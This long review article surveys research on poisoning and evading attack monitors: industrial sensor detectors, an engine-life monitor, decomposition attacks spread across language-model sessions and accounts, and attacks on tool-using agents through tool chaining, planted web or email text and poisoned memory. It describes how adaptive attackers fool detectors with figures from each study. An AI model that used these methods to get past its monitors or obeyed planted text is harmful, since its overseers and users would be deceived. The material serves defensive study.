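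Kravchik and Shabtai tried ten attacks and could hide only four from the detector, all at a reduced size. One of the four needed no poisoning, because the smaller version already fell below the alarm threshold. Halving the threshold stopped that attack, and adding two related sensors to the model stopped the other three. They concluded that detectors for physical systems are hard to poison because the data have a strong internal structure.

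*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) overturned that conclusion two years later. It tested seven attacks on the same plant's tank-level sensors. The halfway method hid six of them at every detector setting, and the seventh when the detector examined only two readings at a time. The method required at most 39 poisoned sequences, and often fewer than ten.

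The two results are hard to reconcile exactly because the experiments differed in several ways. Many of the original attacks reported values far outside the normal range. In the later study, the group simulated the attacks by altering normal recordings, and none changed a reading by more than the width of the normal range. The retraining procedure also differed. But two of the attacks used the same four signals in both studies, and the extra sensors that had prevented poisoning in 2020 did not prevent it in 2022, so the earlier optimism about related sensors was premature.

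Recordings can't react to false data as a real plant would, so Kravchik and colleagues also attacked a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee Eastman process, whose controllers respond to every false reading by adjusting valves. This made the attack much harder to plan, because the false readings disturbed other sensors, which could raise an alarm, and could also shut the plant down too early. The attacker needed one model to predict how the other sensors would respond and another to predict shutdowns, and sometimes had to wait a long time for a suitable moment.

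All four attacks still worked after 4 to 11 poisoned sequences. Without poisoning, the detector raised 73 to 349 alerts during each attack. With poisoning, it raised none during three of the attacks and 71 during the fourth, but only just before the shutdown, too late to be useful.

The most promising remedy in the study was to run two detectors, one examining 2 readings at a time and the other 22. On artificial signals, hiding a fairly large attack took 8 poisoned sequences against the short detector alone, 5 against the long one alone, and 62 against both together. A lower alarm threshold also helped, and on the water plant's records the group could cut it from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing false alarms. These measures make the attacker's task harder, but given unlimited time, the attacker could make the detector accept almost any attack on the artificial signals.

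The attacker's success depended heavily on knowing the detector. When the attacker designed the poison for an autoencoder and the defender used a different kind of network, all 70 attempts failed. The poison still reduced the second network's residuals by a similar amount, so it had moved the baseline in the direction the attacker wanted, but not far enough. An attacker who shifted the baseline further to allow for a different detector might do better.

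### Checking an engine against its own accepted history

A neural network's learned baseline can shift in any direction the training data allow. The engine monitor from the opening example limits that shift with the rule that, between repairs, remaining life can only fall, and by at most one cycle per cycle of use.

Arunkumar and colleagues' monitor keeps the last 30 estimates it accepted for each engine and adjusts them for the cycles that have passed since. An estimate of 80 cycles accepted ten cycles ago implies about 70 now. The median of the adjusted estimates is the baseline. If a new estimate is too far above or below the baseline, or its margin of error extends too far below zero, the monitor sends the decision to a human. Estimates can't exceed 125 cycles, so a healthy engine's estimate may stay at that value for a long time, and the limit on how far an estimate can rise above the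 baseline allows for this. An estimate that raises an alarm doesn't enter the history, so an attack that the monitor detects can't poison it.

That last rule makes false alarms harder to calculate. If the monitor wrongly rejects one estimate, the history doesn't change. The next estimate may then look even more out of place, so one false alarm can lead to a run of them. Neighbouring sensor windows also share 29 of their 30 cycles, so they are far from independent. When the group set thresholds as if the windows were independent, a version that kept five estimates sent 14% of clean windows to a human instead of the intended 5%. The worst-affected tenth of engines had a third or more of their windows sent to a human.

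The solution, trajectory calibration, treats an engine's whole history as one observation. The group ran the complete monitor over clean histories, including its rule for rejecting estimates, and recorded the share of each engine's windows that raised an alarm. They then widened the thresholds until

(sum of the engines' shares + 1) / (number of engines + 1) ≤ 5%

The extra 1 in the numerator represents the worst case for a new engine, in which every window gives a false alarm. Wider thresholds do not always mean fewer alarms, so each engine's share is the highest it reaches at the chosen width or any greater one. Even if no past engine had a false alarm, the left side would be 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of past engines, so a 5% target needs at least 19 eng histories and a 1% target needs 99. Each calibration had only 50, so the method set the threshold to infinity for the 1% target,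 and the monitor never raised an alarm.

With this calibration, the five-estimate version sent 3.4% of clean windows to a human. The 30-estimate version, whose thresholds hadn't needed widening, sent 2.7%. The guarantee covers the average engine, not the worst one, and assumes that new engines behave like the old ones. In a simulation that broke this assumption, the average was still 4.0%, but one of the ten runs reached 6.1%.

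Widening thresholds also lets attackers make larger changes without being detected. In one simulated fleet whose engines all ran to failure, calibration reduced false alarms from 9.8% to 3.3% of windows. The share of healthy windows on which a single hidden step could cause a false repair order rose from 7.6% to 12.3%.

### One hidden step and many

When a covert attacker had only one step, checking against a fixed range left 52.9% of healthy windows open to a false repair order. Comparing each engine with its own history cut that share to 4.6%. The remaining windows presumably come from engines whose estimates were already fairly close to the level at which the agent orders a repair.

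Arunkumar and colleagues compared this monitor with three common defences. The first was a standard outlier detector, which measures how far a sensor window lies from the centre of normal data, allowing for how the sensors usually vary together. The second was training the model itself on attacked data to make its estimates harder to change. The third was an alarm triggered when the estimates from several copies of the model disagreed. The table gives the share of healthy windows that ended in a false repair order.

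| Defence | Clean windows sent to a human | One fixed distortion | One step by an attacker who adapts to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier detector | 1.9% | 0% | 50.4% |
| Training on attacked data | not applicable | 3.7% | 48.5% |
| Disagreement between model copies | 5.0% | 23.5% | 92.5% |
| Engine's own history | 2.7% | 0.6% | 4.6% |

The outlier detector appeared perfect against the fixed distortion, but it failed on half of the healthy windows once the attacker took its threshold into account. It failed because a sensor window can stay close to the centre of normal data and still change the model's estimate greatly. The median undetected change was 54 cycles. The history check limits the estimate directly, so the attacker can't get around it by combining sensor readings in a particular way. An evaluation with only the fixed distortion would have ranked the outlier detector first,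 just ahead of the history check.

The history check's advantage over the fixed range shrank when the attacker could take many steps. A persistent covert attacker could cause a false repair order on 63.8% of healthy windows with the history check and on 100% with the fixed range. Each accepted estimate enters the history, so enough low estimates eventually pull the median down. The attacker has to keep the estimate low for about 15 windows to shift the median of 30 stored estimates, but for only three windows to shift the median of five. Consistent with this, the attacker could cause false orders on 84.8% of healthy windows when the monitor kept ten estimates and on 86.8% when it kept five. The lower bound of 3.4 windows quoted earlier applies once the history already consists of the attacker's values, so attacks on the 30-estimate version probably take longer.

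A designer who tested only single-step attacks would have wrongly chosen the five-estimate version. It allowed a one-step attacker 3.3%, slightly less than the 4.6% the 30-estimate version allowed, but it was much easier to poison.

The results also don't show whether the history check works better than the outlier detector against a persistent attacker, who has time to rewrite the history. The outlier detector compares each window separately with a fixed baseline, so repeating the attack should not help the attacker, and the detector's 50.4% might stay about the same. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the persistent attacker in the experiment could set the estimate to any value within reach, while the attacker facing the outlier detector had to search for a suitable distortion.

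In the persistent test, attacks meant to hide a failing engine succeeded on 22.1% of the relevant windows under every monitor and also without one. The model itself limited these attacks, because the same distortion budget could typically lower an estimate by 67 cycles but raise it by only 9. The earlier result, in which the history check reduced this kind of attack to zero, holds only for a single step.

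More sensitive thresholds help surprisingly little, because a threshold limits the size of each step and a patient attacker can take more steps. For the five-estimate version, the group raised the share of clean windows sent to a human from 3.0% to 16.5%. The persistent attacker's reach fell only from 86.8% to 77.5%, and the cost of human review rose from $1.33 to $7.44 per decision.

An attacker who wants to disrupt the system can do so by setting off its alarms. A distortion designed to trigger the monitor sent 96.1% of decisions to a human, which in effect switched the agent off. This would be obviously abnormal, and a sudden rise in alarms across the fleet would be evidence of an attack. The group suggests testing for such a rise and limiting how often each engine can escalate, but has not evaluated either measure.

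### References that the attacker cannot write

A physical rule limits how the baseline may change, but it needs a starting value, which the engine monitor takes from data the attacker can influence. Arunkumar and colleagues tested a partial fix in which the monitor updated its reference only at scheduled inspections. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the persistent attacker's reach fell to 48.0%, from 63.8% with continuous updating, and false alarms did not increase. With an inspection every 50 cycles, the reach was 65.5%, slightly worse than with continuous updating. At that interval, the reference no longer followed the engine closely, and the monitor had to accept a wider range of estimates.

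Freezing the baseline between inspections helps only if the inspections are frequent, and even then the attacker succeeded on almost half of the healthy windows. The group concludes that a full repair needs a reference that the attacker cannot write to. An engineer could supply one by measuring the engine's wear directly, since false sensor readings can't change that measurement. But if the engineer merely confirms the estimate on the screen, the inspection may make the attacker's value the official one.

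Where no physical measurement exists, an operator can keep a frozen copy of an earlier baseline next to the updating one. The updating baseline is used for daily detection, and the monitor raises a separate alarm when the two differ too much. If legitimate change moves the baseline by θ every three months and the operator sets this alarm at θ, someone has to review the baseline about four times a year, which seems manageable. In the example with 1,000 readings and constant weighting, an attacker who controlled all the data would trigger the first review after 1,000 readings, or about a week. Without the frozen copy, the same attacker could move the average by 5θ in 35 days without raising an alarm.

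The review works only if the reviewer compares the new baseline with the last one that somebody verified independently. Comparing it with the last approved baseline repeats the monitor's mistake. If an agent's normal spending rises by 10% at each of ten reviews, every reviewer sees a modest increase, but the approved level ends up 2.6 times its starting value. A reviewer who looks only at the monitor's records may also find nothing wrong, because a successful poisoning attack leaves records in which every reading was normal at the time. The useful evidence is outside those records, such as a stock count or customers' complaints about missing refunds.

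## Experiments on requests spread over time and accounts

An engine has only one history, so an attacker who controls its sensors has to shift its baseline. A user of a language-model service can avoid a bad history more easily by opening another account. That history is often the only evidence of an attack. As in the earlier chat assistant example, an attacker can split a harmful task into requests that programmers, students or scientists may also make, so a stateless test has nothing to detect. Providers have already reported campaigns of this kind.

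In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split each of 600 harmful goals into five neutral questions and put the questions to eight language models. On average, the models answered about 90% of the questions without refusing any part, partly refused 7% and refused 3% outright.

### Repeated queries to image classifiers

Researchers tried stateful monitoring on image classifiers before they tried it on language models. An attacker typically submits thousands of nearly identical images to find a tiny change that makes a classifier mislabel a picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a defence that stores each account's queries and flags any new query that is too close to the 50 most similar earlier ones. With a threshold that would flag 0.1% of ordinary images, standard attacks triggered at least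 200 detections on average, so an attacker who lost an account at each detection would have needed at least 200 accounts.

In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) later used adaptive attacks to raise the success rate against four such monitors from almost 0% to almost 100%. The attacks worked because each rejection reveals something about what the monitor considers similar. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper bounds on the detection rates of a broad class of these monitors and shows how detection trades off against false positives.

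One of the four monitors, Blacklight, compares each query with those from all accounts, so it works without linking accounts to each other. It clears its memory about once a day, and its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish the fastest attack. Pooling queries makes sense for images, because two nearly identical pictures are suspicious whoever sends them. But the pieces of a harmful task may have little in common, and honest users send similar requests all the time.

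### A buffer of each user's most suspicious requests

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark for monitors that follow a user's history. To find questions that an attacker would need a strong model to answer, the team kept only those that weak models without safeguards got wrong, safety-trained models refused, and strong models without safeguards could answer. About 1% of the generated candidates passed all the filters, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology and a smaller set in cybersecurity.

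OpenAI's GPT-5 refused nearly all of the biology questions when asked directly, so it answered 1% correctly. The best of four jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, raised that share to 19%. Splitting the questions into pieces raised it to 51%. For some models with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks worked at least as well as splitting.

The pieces were also harder to detect than jailbreaks. The group scored detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5. Llama Guard, a small model that classifies requests as safe or unsafe, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks and 0.60 on the pieces. After training on examples of the same attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

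A monitor that reads several of a user's requests together has more evidence than one that reads each request alone. The simplest version reads the latest requests, up to the model's input limit, which the group put at about 30 requests. This rolling window worked when half of an attacker's requests were harmful. It failed when the attacker sent many harmless requests in between, because these pushed the harmful ones out of the window. The moving averages described earlier have the same weakness against bursts separated by long pauses.

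The group's alternative scores every request separately and keeps the 30 most suspicious ones in a buffer, however old they are. A language model then reads the buffer and decides whether the user is pursuing something harmful. Harmless padding doesn't push the harmful requests out, as long as the harmful ones score higher on average. CUSUM's total falls during a quiet period, but requests stay in the buffer until more suspicious ones replace them.

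Reading the buffer raised AUC from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, and from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B. The next table gives precision when the monitor catches 90% of the attacks.

| Harmful share of an attacker's requests | Precision, each request alone | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | below 0.1% | 17% |

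Even with the buffer, 81% to 87% of alarms were false. Brown and colleagues call these percentages false-positive rates, but they are shares of alarms, and the share of honest users who trigger an alarm could be much lower. Attackers are probably far rarer on a real service than in the experiment, so an even larger share of alarms would be false there.

The buffer's steady precision is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because one column counts requests and the other counts users. The simulated users also had between 10 and 400 past requests. If those histories produced the last row, most attackers in it had sent no harmful requests, so no monitor could have told them from honest users. The 17% may then just be the share of attackers among the simulated users. The group reports that padding can still significantly raise false positives for every classifier it tried.

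Honest heavy users could also seem more suspicious than honest light users. If the suspicion scores of honest requests followed a normal distribution, the 30 highest of 400 would average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, and the 30 highest of 4,000 would average 2.8. To be fair, a monitor would have to compare each user with others whose histories are equally long.

### Searching other sessions and accounts

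The buffer depends on knowing which requests are linked. Liao and colleagues instead search past requests from separate sessions for any that might serve the same goal as a new one. Ordinary search tools are poorly suited to this because they look for similar meaning, and requests with the same goal can seem unrelated. For example, questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration could all belong to one robotics project. Liao and colleagues therefore trained a small model to place requests with a shared goal close together, and gave the nearest matches to a second model that judged them as a set.

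On reworded requests, the search model's ten nearest matches included 65% of the related requests, compared with 59% for the best general-purpose model, which is more than 25 times as large. Given five matches to read, the judging models recognised 59% to 77% of the requests that belonged to harmful goals, with precision of 86% to 95%. Better search alone would add little, because the best judge still missed 22% when given five requests that did share the goal.

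The search also worked among 50,000 real user requests, where the nearest match came from the right goal 96% of the time. This fell to 77% after the group added five look-alikes for each request that were similar in meaning but served other goals. In the hardest version of the test, the five search models found the right goal for only 51% to 62% of harmful requests, compared with 88% to 96% of harmless ones. A wrong match can hide an attack or make unrelated people's requests look like one.

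The high precision comes from a test set with many harmful goals. Liao and colleagues say their experiments do not establish how common such attacks are in practice, because that would require private records from providers. Without that number, nobody can calculate how many of the monitor's alarms would be real.

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that groups requests from all accounts as they arrive. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. When several moderately suspicious requests from different sessions collect in one group, a language model reads them together. This step is rare, so about 99% of traffic hardly slows down.

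The researchers hid simulated cyberattack campaigns among 100 times as many harmless conversations. The monitor that groups conversations caught 65.8% of the campaigns while wrongly refusing something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. At the same error rate, a monitor that reads each conversation alone caught 55%. To catch 85%, the grouping monitor had to wrongly refuse something in 4.3% of harmless conversations, and the single-conversation monitor in 9%. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its harmful requests, so some of the attack may already have been complete by then.

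An error rate of 1.47% would disrupt 14,700 conversations in every million. Harmful conversations made up about 1% of the traffic, probably far more than on a real service, and the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. Brown and colleagues say their monitor helps but does not solve the problem.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor, knowing fully how it worked. An early version kept ambiguous requests in memory for too long and raised too many false alarms. The exercise also showed that the monitor could catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same attempt under different accounts. How much grouping helps in practice depends largely on whether real attackers do this too.

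### What the request record cannot show

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) analyse what a monitor can do if attackers leave no traces of this kind. They distinguish linkable groups, which are requests that a service can link, such as all those from one account, from access coalitions, which are people or teams who can combine all the answers they receive. One coalition may use several accounts that nobody can link, and one office account may serve several unrelated people.

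Suppose three accounts each ask for a different piece of a harmful task. They may belong to three programmers with separate jobs, or to one attacker who will put the pieces together outside the service. The wording, times and accounts could be identical in both cases. Sun and colleagues prove that any monitor working from this record must then make the same decisions in both, so it can't distinguish blocking an attack from blocking an honest programmer. The result also covers everything the service computes from the requests, including its own draft answers, so a smarter model would not help.

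Patterns in the record can still be useful despite the proof, because attackers may reuse wording or open accounts in bursts, as the people testing the grouping monitor did. But a monitor that relies on these patterns assumes attackers will behave this way, and an adaptive attacker has a reason to behave differently.

If nothing visible distinguishes the attacker's requests, the cost of stopping a task is easy to calculate. Suppose a task needs three pieces, and that for each attack request there are 10 honest requests for piece A, 40 for piece B and 25 for piece C. The attacker needs all three, so the cheapest complete defence is to block everyone who asks for A, at a cost of 10 honest requests. Blocking A in only half of all campaigns, chosen at random, halves the cost and stops half the attacks. For a set of tasks, Sun and colleagues obtain

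lowest possible attack success = 1 − *B*/*D*

Here *B* is the number of honest requests the defender is willing to block, and *D* is the total, over all tasks, of honest requests for each task's least-requested piece. In the paper's data, *D* is 1,998, or 17.5% of the 11,393 honest requests for the relevant pieces. A defender willing to block only 1% of those 11,393 requests therefore can't bring attack success on the worst-protected task below about 94%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect understanding of every request.

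### When honest users have recognisable histories

The calculation changes if honest users come back. A company's account might request the same function every week, while an attack comes from an account new to the service. The service can then block the first request for a critical piece from an unfamiliar group and allow later ones from the groups it knows. In the most favourable arrangement, this wrongly blocks about one honest request for each of the 91 tasks in the data, or 0.8% of the 11,393 honest requests, and reduces the attack success rate to zero.

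This is also a comparison with a user's own past, but here a long history counts in the user's favour. The result assumes that the attack comes through a new group, so an attacker with an established account would look like a regular customer. The experiments on moving baselines would suggest this weakness.

Most services probably fall between the two extremes. Sun and colleagues randomly divided the honest requests into groups in many different ways and applied the same rule with a 1% limit on wrongful blocks. The median attack success rate was 80%, and 90% of the results were between 36% and 91%.

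Letting people retry after a refusal weakens even the best case. With wrongful blocks held at 1%, the attack success rate rises from zero to 37% if everyone gets two attempts, and to 92% with sixteen. Part of this increase arises because the limit counts every block, so an honest newcomer who is refused sixteen times counts sixteen times. By the group's formulas, retries don't worsen the ideal trade-off if the limit applies instead to the share of honest jobs that fail completely.

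Real monitors have a further problem with retries because their decisions vary with the wording of a request and the account that sends it. In a favourable setting, two simple monitors held attack success to 9% and 0% on the first attempt, but it rose to 99% for both after one retry. In another experiment, attackers who learned only from whether the service allowed or blocked their requests succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for attackers who never adjusted. The defender can't learn from the same decisions because nobody tells the defender which blocks were right.

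### A test with matched honest requests

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on 91 programming tasks related to cyberattacks, which they ran only in an isolated environment. Commercial models refused each task as a whole but supplied all 365 pieces the tasks were split into. The researchers also generated 11,393 requests for the same pieces in innocent contexts, checking that the answers passed the same tests, and added 1.5 million unrelated requests from public collections. An acceptable monitor could wrongly block at most 1% of the innocent requests for those pieces and 0.5% of the unrelated requests.

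The group compared ten policies. One was to do nothing, eight were monitors that a service could run, and one had privileged information about which piece each request would supply. The table shows some of them, with thresholds set on separate data and one attempt per piece. The last row is a reference point outside the ten.

| Policy | Matched honest requests blocked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
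| No defence | 0% | 100% |
| Groups across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 0% | 100% |
| Running summary of related requests | 0.6% | 97.6% |
| Classifier using words and letters | 1.3% | 94.6% |
| Comparison with known pieces | 1.4% | 93.9% |
| Exact knowledge of pieces, separate record per group | 0% | 100% |
| Exact knowledge of pieces, one record for all users | 22.3% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 0% | 0% |

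None of the ten was adequate. The best monitor within both limits, the running summary, stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. On 11 families of tasks new to the monitors, when honest demand for the pieces was highest, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks succeed on the first attempt and 100% after one retry. When there were far fewer honest requests for the same pieces, the running summary reduced first-attempt success to 40%, but success rose to 84% with five attempts. Monitoring may therefore be more useful for capabilities that few honest people need.

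The monitors failed to detect who would end up with an answer, even though they identified what a request would supply. Five of eight scoring methods separated requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. But across 1,381 threshold settings on the unfamiliar tasks, the monitors typically blocked attack requests only 1.03 times as often as matched honest ones.

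These results look much worse than the 65.8% that the grouping monitor achieved in its own test, but the honest traffic explains much of the difference. Brown and colleagues hid their attacks among general coding and web tasks, few of which would have overlapped with the attacker's requests. Their monitor also made more errors than this test allowed. The adapted version may also have been weaker than the original, because its score hardly varied between requests once the group removed a construction flaw from the test data.

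That flaw was a standard opening passage in all the generated honest requests. Four of the language-model judges read only the first 400 characters, so they often stopped before the actual request. With the passage removed, the monitors could still recognise relevant pieces, but they were no better, or barely better, than chance at separating the original attack requests from the honest ones. The tasks and honest requests are also artificial, and there are no public data on how often real users' requests overlap with an attacker's. The proof is stronger evidence than the test scores, but it applies to a real service only to the extent that attackers there can blend in with honest users.

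If one honest request in 1,000 asks for a piece of some protected task, the two limits allow 10 wrongful blocks among the matched requests and 4,995 among the unrelated ones in every million honest requests. Refusing the least-requested piece of every task to everyone would block only about 175 of the matched requests, if the service could recognise those pieces perfectly. Attackers could not get around this refusal by retrying or opening new accounts. But almost all of the harm would fall on people with a legitimate need, such as security researchers, who would lose the same functions every time.

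### Evidence from outside the record

Scoped authorisation eases that burden by restricting the critical pieces to people who have shown that they need them, so those 175 requests lead to a check instead of a refusal. A harmful task needs all its pieces, so restricting one is enough, and the defender can choose the one whose restriction inconveniences the fewest people. However, someone has to do the checks, and independent researchers and students may find it harder to prove a need than employees of large companies.

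Verified identity would let a service combine all of one person's requests into a single history. Brown and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks, and note that banks already have to identify their customers. Such checks would make monitors like their buffer much harder to avoid, but would not stop several people with genuine identities from pooling their answers, or one person from using several providers that don't share records. People who can't produce the required documents, or who have good reasons to stay anonymous, would lose access.

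Charging for new accounts preserves anonymity but deters only attackers with little to gain. If an account cost $5, the 200 accounts that Chen and colleagues estimated for image attacks would cost $1,000. That might deter a prankster, but not the patient refund thief described earlier, who could expect to take about $7,200 before the monitor raised an alarm and could repeat the theft with each new history. A fee high enough to stop such a thief would also exclude many honest users.

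All of these measures work better with longer records, but keeping those records puts the people in them at risk. Liao and colleagues list privacy, consent, retention and control over access among the problems that a searchable bank of past requests would raise. Storing less helps only partly. Chen and colleagues kept compact encodings instead of the original images, partly for privacy, but an encoding has to reveal which queries resemble each other or the monitor can't use it. The buffer needs only 30 requests per user, but they are the ones that look worst out of context, and leaking them could seriously harm an honest novelist or toxicologist.

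Sun and colleagues also mention privacy-preserving credentials, which could in principle let users prove that two requests come from the same verified person without revealing a name. The service would still hold a linked history, and its contents might identify the user. Deleting the history sooner reduces that risk, but a service that erases requests after 30 days can't connect two pieces of a task that arrive six weeks apart.

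## Experiments on agents with tools and memory

An agent with long-term memory may keep notes from a conversation even after the service deletes the conversation, and an attacker can exploit those notes in later sessions.

An agent's own past also makes a poor baseline. A water plant does much the same work every day, so a lasting change in its residuals can indicate an attack. An agent might summarise emails on Monday and delete 3,000 old files on Tuesday because its user asked for both. A new model version or an extra tool can also change how it handles the same task, which is one reason companies struggle to define normal behaviour for their agents.

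Stored memory makes slow attacks harder to detect. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants false or malicious content in an agent's stored memory to change what the agent does in a later task. The harm may come months after the attacker last touched the system. A monitor would first see the agent read an email and write a note, as it does every day, and later see it follow its own notes.

### Five kinds of long attack

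Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, tested agents built on six language models with 644 malicious tasks in 28 simulated settings, such as an office workspace and an online shop. They used five kinds of attack:

- In intent hijacking, a malicious user wears down the agent's refusals over several messages, for instance with invented roles and stories.
- In tool chaining, the user asks for a series of harmless-looking actions that add up to a harmful one.
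- In objective drifting, text planted in web pages gradually shifts the agent's goal, for example from the cheapest product to a particular brand.
- In task injection, planted text leads the agent step by step from the user's task to an extra, malicious one.
- In memory poisoning, planted text enters the agent's memory and affects a later request.

Other language models planned each attack and revised it based on the agent's responses. Tool chaining worked best, succeeding in 73% to 96% of cases depending on the agent. The average success rate across the five attacks ranged from 29% against Claude 4.5 Sonnet to 82% against Qwen-3. These models are at least about a year old, and newer ones may resist attacks better.

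Spreading an attack over several steps helped against some agents but not others. A single planted message succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 2% of cases, and the multi-step version succeeded in 21.5%. For Gemini 3 Flash the figures were 41% and 43%, and neither version ever succeeded against Claude.

Jiang and colleagues then added defences built for single messages. Some were reminders, which either stressed safety in the agent's standing instructions or repeated the user's request at every round. Others were classifiers that checked for malicious text in the user's messages or in the data the agent retrieved. The table gives attack success rates for two of the agents.

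| Attack | GPT-5.1: no defence | Reminder | Classifier | Claude 4.5: no defence | Reminder | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent hijacking | 59.8% | 20.7% | 55.4% | 27.2% | 6.9% | 24.7% |
| Tool chaining | 94.6% | 75.7% | 48.6% | 73.3% | 57.9% | 46.7% |
| Objective drifting | 73.7% | 31.0% | 7.8% | 5.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Task injection | 21.5% | 20.8% | 2.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Memory poisoning | 51.3% | 27.0% | 38.5% | 38.8% | 8.1% | 32.7% |

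With the safety reminder, intent hijacking succeeded against Claude only 6.9% of the time, but tool chaining still succeeded 57.9% of the time. A reminder can help an agent recognise a request it should refuse, but tool chaining may not involve such a request until the last step, if at all.

The classifier worked well against task injection, but memory poisoning still succeeded 31% to 55% of the time across the six agents. One of the group's examples suggests that the classifier may miss these attacks because none of the stored notes reads like an attack. Hidden comments in an email, a piece of code and a product page lead the agent to store three preferences, such as a liking for automated uploads. When the user later asks it to post each line of a file online, the agent treats these preferences as permission and publishes a social security number.

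The comparison measures only attack success, so a defence that blocked everything would have scored perfectly. This matters especially for the classifier, because in a later study from the same laboratory, a similar classifier cut the share of honest tasks an agent completed from 62% to 24%.

### A separate record of the current task

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector called ShadowMem, which carries evidence forward from one step to the next. Before each action, a small language model updates a short record of the task so far, including what the user seems to want, any warning signs, and any resemblance to known attack patterns. The same model, with different instructions, then reads the record and the proposed action and decides whether to allow it.

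ShadowMem compares an action with the user's apparent purpose and the earlier steps of the same task. In one example, an attacker asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to them. ShadowMem records that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor, and blocks the email.

Rereading the full history before every action would give the detector the same information, but the amount of text it reads would grow with the square of the task's length. Over 24 steps, it would read 300 steps' worth of text instead of 24. The short record avoids this, and in the experiments it reduced the extra text processed per task from 12,900 tokens (words or word fragments) to 7,000.

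The group trained the model on labelled examples and tested it on tool chaining. Attack success fell from 100% to 8.3%, and the agent still completed 94.4% of honest tasks. The success rates in this test are multiples of 1/24, so 8.3% probably means that two of 24 attacks succeeded. The split between training and test data left 18 honest tasks for testing, so 94.4% means that ShadowMem wrongly stopped one. With samples this small, either true error rate could be as high as 27%. Even at one in 18, a company whose agents handle 1,000 tasks a day would have about 56 wrongly stopped each day.

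Without training, the same design blocked every attack but also every honest task. A detector trained to read the full history instead of the short record let 16.7% of attacks succeed and 77.8% of honest tasks finish. This suggests that the short record works better, though the difference in attack success may be only two cases.

ShadowMem did better against planted text. In simulated banking and office-chat tasks, it cut the success rate of a multi-step injection attack from 93–98% to zero on all three agents tested. With it, two of the agents completed about one fewer legitimate task in every 37, and the third completed as many as before. When the group left this attack out of the training data, its success rate rose to 5.7%, which means much of what the detector learned from simpler attacks carried over.

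### Who writes the record

An adaptive attacker makes the difference between the two tests clearer. Wang and colleagues first had attackers insert instructions aimed at the detector, such as a claim that the security team had already approved the action. The trained detector mostly recorded these instructions as warning signs, and tool-chaining attacks succeeded in at most 12.5% of cases.

They then let the attacker read the detector's record and its reasons for each refusal, and used a strong coding agent to rewrite the attack. The attack success rate rose to 25%. In one case, the attacker wanted the agent to delete a confidential document. The rewritten request described the file as an outdated export, said that an approved copy existed elsewhere, and explained in advance why the file still carried a confidential label. ShadowMem accepted this because nothing in the task contradicted it.

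The same method failed completely when the attacker could only plant text in what the agent read. The user's original request was then genuine, whereas a malicious user writes the request as part of the attack. No matter how the attacker phrased an instruction to message a stranger, it didn't fit the genuine request. As with the engine monitor, the detector is much harder to fool if its reference includes something the attacker can't write.

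The record also covers a short span. Attacks in the tool-chaining test averaged 3.4 turns, and the longest had 24. The training did little to reward remembering anything for long. In scoring an update to the record, a correct decision one step later counted a quarter as much as an immediate one, so a decision ten steps later counted about a millionth as much. For the injection test, later decisions didn't count at all. Giving later decisions almost the same weight as immediate ones made the training unstable and the results worse.

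The record starts empty with each new task, so if an attacker planted a note in one session and exploited it in another, the detector would have no record of the first session. Wang and colleagues exclude memory poisoning from their threat model.

### How long a poisoned memory lasts

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) followed poisoned memories across sessions. Its 155 sequences of simulated office, travel, banking and chat tasks each had 3 to 60 sessions. The agent started every session with an empty conversation but could retrieve notes from earlier sessions. The attacker's only action was to add malicious text to one tool result, usually in the first session. In a typical attack, an email falsely states that the user wants copies of all outgoing invoices sent to a certain address.

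The group compared five memory systems that store different things, such as extracted facts or linked notes. Four of them stored some version of the poison in nearly every run. The fifth, Mem0, which extracts facts from each session, stored it in 61% of runs.

The share of later tasks in which the agent did what the attacker wanted varied much more, as the table shows. For the second column, another language model had improved the wording of the poison by trial and error. For the last column, the tasks came from all four areas and the memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations, so those figures aren't directly comparable with the others.

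| Memory system | Original poison | Improved poison | Mixed tasks after a long history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 21.0% | 44.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | 7.8% | 9.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | 15.3% | 46.3% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 7.9% | 21.0% | 2.6% |
| Memora | 20.4% | 29.8% | 5.3% |

A full memory weakened the attack, mainly because the agent could retrieve other notes instead of the poison. But even an attack that works on a low share of tasks can affect many agents. With Memora, the poison worked at least once in 45% of the sequences that followed a long history.

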